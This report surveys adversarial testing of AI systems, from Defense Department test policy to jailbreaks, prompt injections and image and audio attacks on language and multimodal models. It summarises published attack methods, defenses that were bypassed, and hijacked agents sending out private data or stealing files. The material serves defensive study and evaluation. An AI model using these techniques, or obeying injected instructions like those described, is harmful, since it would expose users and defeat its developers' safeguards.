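The Defense Department already has general rules for testing military AI. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December 2024, sets out responsibilities and procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing takes place in conditions close to those of real use. The manual comes from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). According to DOT&E, it is part of a new policy that consists of one instruction and five manuals.

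The Department of Defense (2025) has a separate guidebook on autonomous systems for earlier tests, during development. Its recommended methods include "runtime assurance, continuous testing, adversarial testing, and cognitive instrumentation". The term "adversarial testing" does not specify what the attacker should know. It could describe an attack by someone who has the weights and has studied the defense, or the attack in HEART's beginner's tutorial, which ignored the defense. A program manager who wanted a reassuring result could choose the second and still accurately call it adversarial testing.

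Three months after the manual took effect, DARPA judged that the department had well-established guidelines for operational testing of cybersecurity but that "the same cannot be said for AI security". Bastian added that no defense organization had proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams. DARPA was justifying a new program, so it had an interest in saying this. Both statements predate the 2025 guidebook.

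The cybersecurity rules could provide a way to specify what an attacker knows. Under them, testing moves from cooperative assessments, in which testers work with the people responsible for the system, to adversarial ones, in which testers act like an enemy. Bastian's slides propose the same sequence for AI. Testers could receive the weights and the details of any defense during the cooperative stage, then have to attack without being given that information during the adversarial stage. The first stage would show how much damage a fully informed attacker could do, and the second would show how hard it is to get the information. DARPA hopes that DOT&E, the office behind the manual, will be among the organizations that adopt SABER's methods, so DOT&E may eventually have to decide whether to require both stages.

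## Adaptive attacks on language-model safeguards

SABER excludes language models, so the public evidence about attacks on them comes mainly from universities, AI companies and civilian government institutes. Developers protect these models with safeguards, such as training them to refuse harmful requests or filtering their inputs and outputs. Attackers use two main kinds of input to get past these safeguards.

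A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to do something its developer tried to prevent, such as explaining how to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by putting instructions in an email, web page or file, which a model may follow when it reads the text while working for the user. The danger is greatest with agents, which can send messages or delete files. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attributes the vulnerability to the way developers combine their own instructions and outside data into a single input, with no clear boundary between them.

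### What changes from images to text

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly, from 100 to 101, but can change a token only by replacing it with another. Gradients are therefore much less useful for attacking text than for attacking images, because a gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a large one.

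Suppose the gradient predicts that three replacements will raise the attacker's score by 3, 2 and 1. The attacker runs the model with each of them and finds that the real changes are −1, 0.5 and 2, so the replacement that the gradient ranked first is the worst of the three. The gradient can still help narrow a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens to a shortlist, but the attacker has to test the shortlist by running the model.

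That testing takes a lot of computation. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, runs the model 256,000 times to optimize 20 tokens (512 times in each of 500 rounds). Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues estimate in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) that such attacks take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. Word order also makes the search harder. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *AutoDAN* (2023) that changing an early word can alter the meaning of the whole sentence, whereas changing one pixel hardly affects a picture.

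Early text attacks were poor tests of safeguards. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) reported that the best attacks of the time failed to find a successful input even in test cases where researchers knew one existed.

Researchers also have no agreed perturbation budget for text, because a jailbreaker has no reason to care whether a prompt looks strange. Jain and colleagues proposed instead limiting how many times the attacker may run the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and argue that a defense isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. A computing limit helps estimate how much computing an attack needs, but it can make a weak defense look strong, much as stopping PGD after ten steps did for image defenses.

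Finally, success is harder to judge for attacks on language models than for attacks on image classifiers, because an image has a correct label, while a jailbroken answer may be partial, wrong or useless. Jain and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of 29 phrases typical of refusals, including "I'm sorry" and "illegal". This rule can count nonsense as a success, and it counts a detailed harmful answer as a failure if the answer contains the word "illegal".

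Many researchers now use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, but an attack can fool the judge. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successes by hand because one of their automated attacks had learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed little about the defense. Prompt injections are usually easier to judge because a tester can check whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file.

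### Deceiving a model or retraining a copy

Someone who has a model's weights may not need a jailbreak, because they can retrain their own copy until it stops refusing and run it without filters. Jain and colleagues concluded that adversarial inputs are unnecessary against such a copy. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute confirms that basic techniques remove refusals cheaply. The developer can't fix the copy afterward because it is on someone else's computer.

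Retraining a copy of a model does not change the one that another organization is running. To hijack a company's agent, an attacker still needs a deceptive input, even if the agent uses an open-weight model. Having the weights helps the attacker design and test that input in private. An attacker may also develop a jailbreak on an open model and try it on a more capable closed one, as Zou and colleagues did with ChatGPT.

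White-box tests are therefore most relevant to prompt injection against systems built on open-weight models. They are less relevant to misuse by the model's owner, who has an easier method.

### Text defenses at the end of GARD

GARD began before chatbots were in wide use, but by 2023 it was helping to fund research on them. The most useful starting point is the study by Jain and colleagues, who tried three standard ideas from image defense on text. They worked at the University of Maryland, as did several of AutoDAN's developers. AutoDAN's acknowledgements list GARD, but it is unclear whether GARD also funded Jain's study.

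One defense rejected text that looked like gibberish, as GCG's output usually does. The filter computed perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. The perplexity is 20 if every token had a probability of 1 in 20, and 10,000 if every token had a probability of 1 in 10,000.

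At most 1% of GCG's prompts got past the perplexity filter on any of five models. Jain and colleagues then tried a white-box adaptive attack that optimized for low perplexity as well as a harmful answer. Nearly all of the new prompts passed a filter that measured the whole text, but only 20% passed one that checked ten tokens at a time. Giving low perplexity more weight made the attack ineffective. With a shorter attack, 32% of prompts passed the stricter filter. The filters also rejected up to about one in ten ordinary requests.

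In a second defense, another model paraphrased each prompt, which tended to remove the attacker's text. The table shows how often three models complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Attack | Attack, after paraphrasing | Harmful request with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing almost eliminated the effect of the attack on Vicuna and Guanaco. Alpaca complied with nearly every request even without the attack, so the defense had little to restore. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by roughly 10% to 15%. These figures come from an attack that was not adapted to the paraphrasing. Jain and colleagues showed in one example that someone with the paraphrasing model's weights could make it reproduce the hostile text exactly, but they did not measure a success rate.

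Adversarial training, the most durable defense for images, did not protect the language models. Creating a single GCG attack could take hours, so the researchers could not generate new ones throughout training and instead trained on prompts written by people. The models still complied with 95% to 96% of requests that included an attack.

Jain and colleagues found filtering and paraphrasing more promising for text than they had been for images, and suggested treating white-box robustness as only an aspiration. They also warned that better attack algorithms might soon change that assessment. The following month, Zhu and colleagues introduced AutoDAN, which uses gradients to write fluent text. Its prompts had lower perplexity than typical user requests, so no perplexity threshold could block them without also blocking ordinary users. The perplexity filter had survived its earlier white-box test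 mainly because the attack algorithm was weak. Zhu and colleagues developed the prompts with white-box access to open models, but found that they also transferred to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and did so better than GCG's gibberish when each attack was optimized on a single model.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a certified defense, whose guarantee does not depend on how good the attack is. The defense uses a filter that classifies requests as harmful or safe. If an attacker can add up to 20 tokens to the end of a request, the defense removes up to 20 tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter on each shortened version. One of these versions must be the original request, so if the filter recognizes that request as harmful, the defense will reject the altered one whatever the attacker added.

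With Llama 2 as the filter, the defense had a certified detection rate of 92% on a standard set of harmful requests and accepted 97% of safe ones. Checking the text takes only 21 runs of the filter, but it takes many more if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere. For a 50-token request with 20 tokens added, it takes up to about 1,400 runs if the added tokens form one block in an unknown place, and more than 10¹⁷ if they may be scattered anywhere.

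The proof also assumes that the attacker only adds tokens to the original request. The guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker rewrites the request, perhaps by presenting it as part of a story.

### The twelve defenses in "The Attacker Moves Second"

By 2025, developers had published many more defenses for text. Most had tested them on fixed collections of old attack prompts, or with a standard algorithm that they had not adapted to the defense. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published re-tests of twelve of these defenses. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Carlini and Tramèr, who had worked on the 2020 study of thirteen image defenses.

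Three of the defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to distinguish trusted text from outside data, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the data, and RPO adds an instruction that an algorithm has optimized to prevent jailbreaks.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are defenses that train a language model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign are meant to stop prompt injections.

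Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that run alongside the model and look for hostile text.

The remaining two defenses rely on information that the attacker supposedly lacks. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the outside text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably interfered with it. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from the outside text rather than the user.

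Nasr and colleagues attacked these defenses with four methods. The first used gradients. The second trained a language model to write attacks through reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that come closer to succeeding. The third was an automated search in which a language model revised earlier attempts using feedback from the target. In the fourth, people attacked the defenses in a public competition.

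They used the search to attack eight of the defenses in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where agents handle tasks such as email and travel bookings. The table gives the results for seven of them with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Utility" is AgentDojo's score for how well the agent does its ordinary work, and the last two columns are attack success rates.

| Defense | Utility | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
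|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard did best against the search, but it cut the agent's utility almost in half. PromptGuard and the two prompting defenses reduced utility little but gave the agent almost no protection.

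MetaSecAlign, the eighth defense, is itself a model. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 2%, and the search raised this to 96%. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tested against StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues bypassed it every time and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

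Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. But some low rates were due more to the model than to the defense. The fixed attack succeeded only 1% of the time against Spotlighting when the underlying model was MetaSecAlign, which was already trained to resist prompt injections. With Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the success rate only from 30% to 28%, so even a weak test would have shown that the defense did little.

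OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. The fixed attack never worked on it, even with no added defense, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. The search's success rate fell to 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search would overcome these defenses too. They haven't shown this, but they may be right, because they ran the search only once per scenario and its results varied a lot between runs.

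### What the attackers knew

Most of these attacks were adaptive, but few were white-box. Only the gradient attack needed the model's weights, and the researchers tried it on just one defense, RPO. It succeeded 96% of the time, slightly less often than the reinforcement-learning attack, which did not use gradients.

When a black-box attack beats a white-box one, it is a warning sign of gradient masking in an image defense, but for text it may only mean that gradient methods are still weak. Nasr and colleagues call these methods unreliable and generally recommend the others. If gradient methods remain unreliable, having the model's weights helps an attacker less with text than with images, although the newer algorithms described in *Claudini* (2026) suggest that these methods are improving.

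Knowledge of the defense was more clearly useful. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of each defense's paper, along with scores based partly on the target model's output probabilities. The search received the filters' confidence scores. Against MELON on the Llama 3.3 model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense. With full details of how MELON worked, it found text that behaved differently in MELON's two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

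In the automated attack on Data Sentinel, the attacking model made almost no progress at first, then found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly improved them. A tester with less time might have stopped during the early failures and reported that the defense was secure.

### The human attackers

More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes for hijacking AgentDojo agents. They could see an agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, but the organizers hid the names of the models and did not say whether a defense was present. The participants were therefore black-box attackers, though they could adapt their attacks to what they saw.

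At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, whereas the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could attempt each scenario while the search had one run of up to 800 queries. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

The success rate per attempt is a poor measure of the defenses because it also depends on who is attacking. With PromptGuard added to one version of Gemini, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent that much easier to hijack, so the participants in the two challenges probably differed in skill or effort.

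These results show that near-zero attack success rates on old prompts are weak evidence of how a defense will perform against a determined attacker. The defenses may still be useful against others. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters, which take few resources to run, for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

### Comparison with the thirteen image defenses

In both this study and the 2020 study of image defenses, researchers chose a variety of published defenses, attacked them mainly with existing ideas, and found every one weaker than its developers had claimed. But the studies differ in three important ways.

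Tramèr and colleagues wrote each attack by hand, whereas Nasr's team used one search program against eight defenses and let a language model do much of the adapting. This is further evidence against the earlier claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, although people still found attacks that the program missed.

Many developers of text defenses did not test them against adaptive attacks, although such tests had become routine for image defenses by 2020. Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of text defenses worse than that of image defenses a decade earlier.

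The third difference is that some image defenses stayed partly robust because they included adversarial training, and none of the twelve text defenses seems to have an equivalent. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign were trained on attack examples, some of them produced by optimization, but Nasr and colleagues compare them with image models trained on fixed or weak attacks, which also failed. These results therefore don't show that better adversarial training would fail for text, but it would take a lot of computation for the reasons Jain and colleagues gave.

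Nasr and colleagues defeated all twelve defenses they tested, but they left out "plan-then-execute" systems, such as CaMeL, because they knew that their attacks could not work against these systems in most of the chosen scenarios. The result therefore does not cover the type of defense most likely to succeed.

### Government tests

In experiments published in January 2025, CAISI used AgentDojo to test whether attackers could hijack an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on held-out office tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments.

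The 11% and 81% figures come from the same model and the same kind of task, so the difference between them is a good measure of how much a fixed test can miss. CAISI does not report giving the testers access to the model's weights, which this kind of trial and error would not have required.

CAISI also tested five harmful tasks, including running a malicious program and stealing files. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 25 attempts raised the figure to 80%. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed, so the 80% figure suggests that attacks worked much better on some tasks than on others. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, partly because some do far more damage. In a later evaluation, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US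 models.

The UK AI Security Institute has concentrated on jailbreaks, particularly universal ones, which work on many different harmful requests to the same system. By December 2025 it had found at least one universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The institute also measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

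The institute reports working with AI companies on these tests but does not describe the tests as white-box. It did have the weights of the open-weight systems it tested, which were generally among the quickest to defeat.

### Results from 2026

A much larger competition in 2026 had a similar result. Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing, and they succeeded against every model. The security company Gray Swan designed the contest with CAISI, the UK institute and several AI companies.

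Success in 272,000 attempts doesn't mean that hijacking is easy. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, by the blogger manveerc, says Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a better idea of the rates. With all safeguards on, automated attacks on an agent that operated a computer succeeded 8% of the time on the first attempt and 50% with unlimited attempts. Attacks on the same model in coding tasks had a 0% success rate.

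The coding result is encouraging because it suggests that an agent's surroundings can matter as much as its model. But an automated attack poorly suited to coding would produce the same result. The 2025 competition is a reason for caution, because people succeeded in all the scenarios where the search had failed.

### What layered safeguards achieve

The best evidence of progress is the UK institute's increase from 10 minutes to seven hours. The institute credits safety training, separate models that monitor conversations, and companies' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks quickly. More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. In an earlier competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness across models.

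Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the gains are uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK institute said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Seven hours of expert work is also less than one working day. Still, the institute expects a novice to need far longer, and a company can fix a jailbreak once it learns about it, which forces the attacker to start again.

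Layered filters make a system harder to attack, but an attacker's knowledge can weaken that protection. Suppose, in an invented example, that a system has three filters and a random attack has a one-in-ten chance of passing each. If the chances are independent, an attacker would need about 1,000 attempts on average to pass all three, and fewer if each rejection offered a clue. The company could notice hundreds of failed attempts and close the account before one worked.

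An attacker with copies of the model and filters can make all 1,000 attempts in private and send the company only the one that works. The filters are just as accurate, but the company gets no warning from the failed attempts. Much of the extra work that layers create for an attacker may therefore depend on keeping the filters secret and watching who uses the system. The UK tests measured the time experts needed when attacking in the ordinary way, so the seven hours do not indicate how long the safeguards would delay someone who had stolen them. Jain and colleagues accept this kind of dependence on secrecy as realistic and point out that Apple's Face ID also benefits from it, but it is a weakness by the Kerckhoffs standard.

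Plan-then-execute systems offer protection that does not depend on secrecy. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize today's email and save the summary. The agent chooses its actions before it reads any of the messages, so a hostile email cannot make it forward files, even if the sender knows every weight in the model. The email might still make the summary false. The method also does not suit tasks in which the right action depends on what the messages say, such as paying whatever invoices have arrived. Nasr and colleagues warn that this limit noticeably reduces how much such agents can do.

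## Image and audio attacks on multimodal models

Gradient attacks work poorly on text because an attacker can only swap one token for another. An attacker can change images and sound by tiny amounts, so the methods that GARD's teams studied for image classifiers also work on language models that accept these inputs.

### How a picture reaches a language model

A language model uses a table to convert each token into a vector, or list of numbers, which it then processes. A multimodal model computes similar vectors from a picture. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, the 2023 study cited earlier for its tests of text attacks, describes the usual design in open models. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors that represent its content. The encoder is often a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. A smaller component, the projector, converts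 these vectors into the format of token vectors, which the language model processes along with the prompt. Many audio models use a sound encoder in much the same way.

Suppose token vectors had only two numbers, with (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". Someone typing a prompt can supply only one or the other, but someone uploading a picture can produce (0.60, 0.40), then change a few pixels slightly and get (0.61, 0.39). An attacker with the weights can therefore calculate how each pixel affects the model's answer and run PGD as if the whole system were an image classifier.

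### From a wrong label to a chosen answer

A classifier can only return one of its labels, but a multimodal model writes text, so the attacker can choose a whole sentence. The attacker looks for a change to the picture that minimizes

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to the i-th token of the chosen answer, given the picture, the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the answer has three tokens and the model gives each a probability of 10%. L is 6.9, and the model would write the whole answer about once in 1,000 attempts. If the attack raises each probability to 90%, L falls to 0.32 and the model writes the answer 73% of the time.

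The chosen text might be a false description of the picture, the opening of an answer that the model should refuse to give, or a command that makes an agent act. As with text, a jailbreaker has no reason to make the input look normal, so the perturbation budget matters less. Someone trying to deceive another person's model may need to keep the change faint, because that person might look at the picture.

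### White-box attacks since 2023

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* tested early open multimodal models, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. The researchers started with an image of random noise and optimized it until the model produced a toxic phrase they had chosen. This worked every time. Their best text attack, which could change 30 tokens, succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, the language model inside both LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Since the language model was nearly the same, most of the difference probably came from using images rather than text.

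White-box image attacks on multimodal models have remained easy. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimized images against dozens of open models. Each image jailbroke the model it was made for within 500 optimization steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training, and a single image worked for many harmful requests. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) reported success rates of up to 93% with one image on some models.

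In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) could still make a standard model, LLaVA 1.5, give captions they had chosen nearly 100% of the time at a budget of 4/255. LLaVA 1.5 dates from 2023, so this result is better evidence about the standard design than about the latest open models.

### Agents that look at the screen

Some agents operate a computer by taking screenshots and choosing where to click. *MIP against Agent* (2025) describes an attack on these agents using a malicious image patch, a small altered region of the screen. When the patch appears in a screenshot, the agent carries out the attacker's commands, such as sending the attacker private data. The patches worked with different user requests, screen layouts and agents.

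This is a prompt injection without any hostile text, so a filter that scans for suspicious wording won't detect it. The plan-then-execute systems described in the last section are also hard to apply, because an agent has to look at the screen to know what to click next.

### Attacks through sound

In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2025) hid harmful requests in recordings that still sounded ordinary to people. Their white-box method combined PGD with reinforcement learning and succeeded 60% to 78% of the time on average across two benchmarks and five multimodal models.

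An attacker can also interfere with somebody else's conversation. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) describes a user asking OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio how many stars the solar system has. When the attacker added a plain spoken instruction, the model still correctly answered "one". After the researchers optimized the added sound, the model gave the attacker's chosen response instead. This is a single example, but it involved a closed commercial model.

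An attacker may not need gradients to attack audio models either. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks and defenses on ten open models. One of the strongest attacks was Acoustic Best-of-N, which tries many altered versions of a spoken request and keeps whichever works. Presenting a harmful request as part of a story was also effective, and faster. The defenses that stopped more attacks made the models less useful for ordinary requests.

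### Whether an attack transfers

The most capable models are mostly closed, so attackers often develop attacks on open models and transfer them to the closed ones. The evidence on how often this works looks contradictory.

Schaeffer's group found that their jailbreak images had almost no effect on models other than those they were optimized against, even when the models shared an image encoder or a language model. An image optimized against eight varied models at once jailbroke all eight but no others.

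Attack images transferred better between near-copies of a model. When two models had the same starting weights and one received extra training data, an image made for the first raised the second's score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The attacked model scored about 87.5%. Attacking eight near-copies of the target together worked almost as well as attacking the target itself. However, this did not produce an image that worked on a model whose projector had been through a separate round of training, which suggests that a jailbreak depends heavily on how the projector passes the picture to the language model.

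Later studies found much more transfer, but most had a different aim. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which tries to make a model describe one picture as if it were another. The attacker optimizes the picture against three open versions of CLIP and does not need a language model. The paper's full title gives the success rate as above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

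M-Attack succeeded less often on newer models. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 36% across ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The paper's own attack, O-Attack, used the same three CLIP encoders and succeeded 77% of the time. The main change was to match the target picture in several of each encoder's later layers instead of only the last one. M-Attack's low success rate was therefore partly due to the weakness of the attack, as with many of the image defenses described earlier.

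*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) covers attacks in which an altered image makes an agent break a price limit. This aim falls between causing a false description and a jailbreak. The table compares the main results.

| Source | Aim | Attacked at once | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Jailbreak | 8 varied models | Little or none |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Jailbreak | 8 near-copies of the target | Close to a direct attack, with one exception |
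| *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* | Break a price limit | 1 model | 13–16% on GPT-4o |
| *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* | Break a price limit | 4 models | 45% on GPT-4o |
| Nie and colleagues | False description | 3 encoders | 77% on ten commercial models |

The attacker's aim probably explains most of the disagreement. Encoders from different developers learn to represent similar content in similar ways, so if three of them represent a picture as a street market, a fourth probably will too. A jailbreak must both change what the picture seems to show and get a particular language model to answer a request it was trained to refuse.

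The similarity between models affects attack success for both aims. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on a reference CLIP encoder, 52% on a close relative of CLIP, and 39% and 45% on two other types of encoder. These figures are rounded and preliminary. Attacking two models at once instead of one raised success on GPT-4o from at most 16% to 41%, but attacking four raised it only to 45%.

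Schaeffer's group suggested that their attacks also failed to transfer because there are so many possible images that a search can easily find a pattern that works only on the models it was made for. The number of possible 512-by-512 images has nearly two million digits, compared with about 100 digits for the number of possible 20-token GCG attacks. The group did not claim that transferable jailbreaks were impossible, and said that limited computing power had kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks. Rahmatullaev and colleagues later reported that images optimized against several models did jailbreak models with designs not used in the optimization. Their attack aimed for an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here it is" or other unsafe content, while Schaeffer's group scored answers on whether they were both harmful and useful, so the difference in results may partly reflect different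 definitions of success.

### What a false description can do

Nie and colleagues had the target model describe both the altered picture and the picture it was meant to imitate, and counted the attack as successful if another language model rated the two descriptions more than 50% similar. This is a loose standard, and their limit of 16/255 on pixel changes was also twice the usual one for image classifiers. On six of the commercial models, the success rate fell from 81% to 48% when the limit was halved to 8/255, which is still high for an attacker who never queried the target while building the image.

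False descriptions can be harmful when a company uses a model to screen pictures. O-Attack reduced the share of unsafe pictures detected in a standard collection from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Asking the models to reason for longer did not reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate in the description test rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with high effort, presumably because the extra reasoning started from a misreading of the picture.

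### Robust image encoders

Developers can apply adversarial training to the image encoder alone. One method, FARE, further trains a pretrained CLIP encoder on attacked images while keeping its output close to the original encoder's. Developers can then swap the new encoder into an existing model without retraining the rest, but keeping the output close to the original's limits how robust the encoder can become.

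Developers can instead use adversarial training while the encoder is first learning from large numbers of captioned pictures. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) argued for this because a short round of adversarial training afterward greatly reduced CLIP's performance on unaltered pictures. This approach costs more, and the developer has to train the projector and language model to work with the new encoder.

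Malik and colleagues compared these methods in LLaVA. They measured the model's accuracy on questions about pictures, averaged over four datasets with 500 pictures from each. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255 and used gradients from the whole model. The standard attack used PGD to push the model away from a single correct answer. The stronger attack used several correct answers, then used more precise arithmetic to attack the pictures that the model still got right.

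| Image encoder | No attack | Standard attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Large-scale adversarial training | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, plus adversarial training of the rest of the model | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

Both attacks used the defended model's own gradients, so they accounted for the defense. FARE lost almost half its remaining accuracy under the stronger attack, while the best version lost less than four points. If question answering replaces classification, the best version has a DFOM of 0.55 against the stronger attack, which would have met GARD's target for Phase 1 but not for Phase 2.

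Adversarial training has to start from a robust encoder. When Malik's group applied it to LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, accuracy without an attack fell to 36.5%, and accuracy under the stronger attack stayed at zero. Starting from a robust encoder also reduced toxic answers to white-box image jailbreaks, although the training included no jailbreaks.

The method has drawbacks beyond the loss of a few points of accuracy shown in the table. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision models on natural variations in pictures and found that a robust version of CLIP did worse than the ordinary one in most cases. The results for LLaVA also come from a small model, and it isn't clear how well the method would work in a much larger one. Companies rarely publish how they train their encoders, but if any of the ten commercial models in Nie's tests had adversarial training, it did not stop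 the attack from working on most pictures.

### Random noise and certified defenses

Adding random noise to each picture is a defense that takes much less computation. Malik's group found that it raised an ordinary LLaVA model's accuracy under attack from near zero to about that of the robust models. The improvement held against an attacker who averaged over the noise with EOT, but the researchers concede that it does not extend to a fully white-box adaptive attacker. They recommend noise only as a practical defense against attackers who don't know what the defender does to the picture.

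Randomized smoothing, which also uses noise, can provide a proof of robustness. It needs a vote among a fixed set of labels, but a model will rarely write the same paragraph for two noisy copies of a picture. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) solved this by having a second language model label each answer as harmful or harmless. The vote is then between two labels, and the usual proof applies. The same approach works for a robot that chooses from a short list of actions.

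The computing time is manageable. Because the noisy copies can run in parallel, checking 100 of them with LLaVA 1.6 took about 2.8 seconds on four data-center processors, compared with 1.6 seconds for 50 or fewer. Checking 1,000 took 38 seconds. Using 100 copies instead of 1,000 preserved about 60% of the certified radius.

The protection is very small, however. Seferis's group used noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and accepted a one-in-1,000 chance of error. If all 100 copies produce harmless answers, the certified ℓ2 radius is about 0.75. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values, so an attacker who changes each by 8/255 moves the picture an ℓ2 distance of 18.3, about 24 times the radius. Even 10,000 unanimous copies would give a radius of only 1.6. The proof is computationally feasible for these models, but it covers only changes much smaller than those in the attacks above.

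The certificate also covers only whether the model's answer is harmless, not whether it is true, so an attacker could still cause a false description. The proof does not cover changes to the text of the prompt, and it assumes that the labeling model errs less than half the time and equally often in both directions. For one of the harmful prompts, the method could not certify anything because LLaVA gave mostly harmful answers to the noisy pictures.
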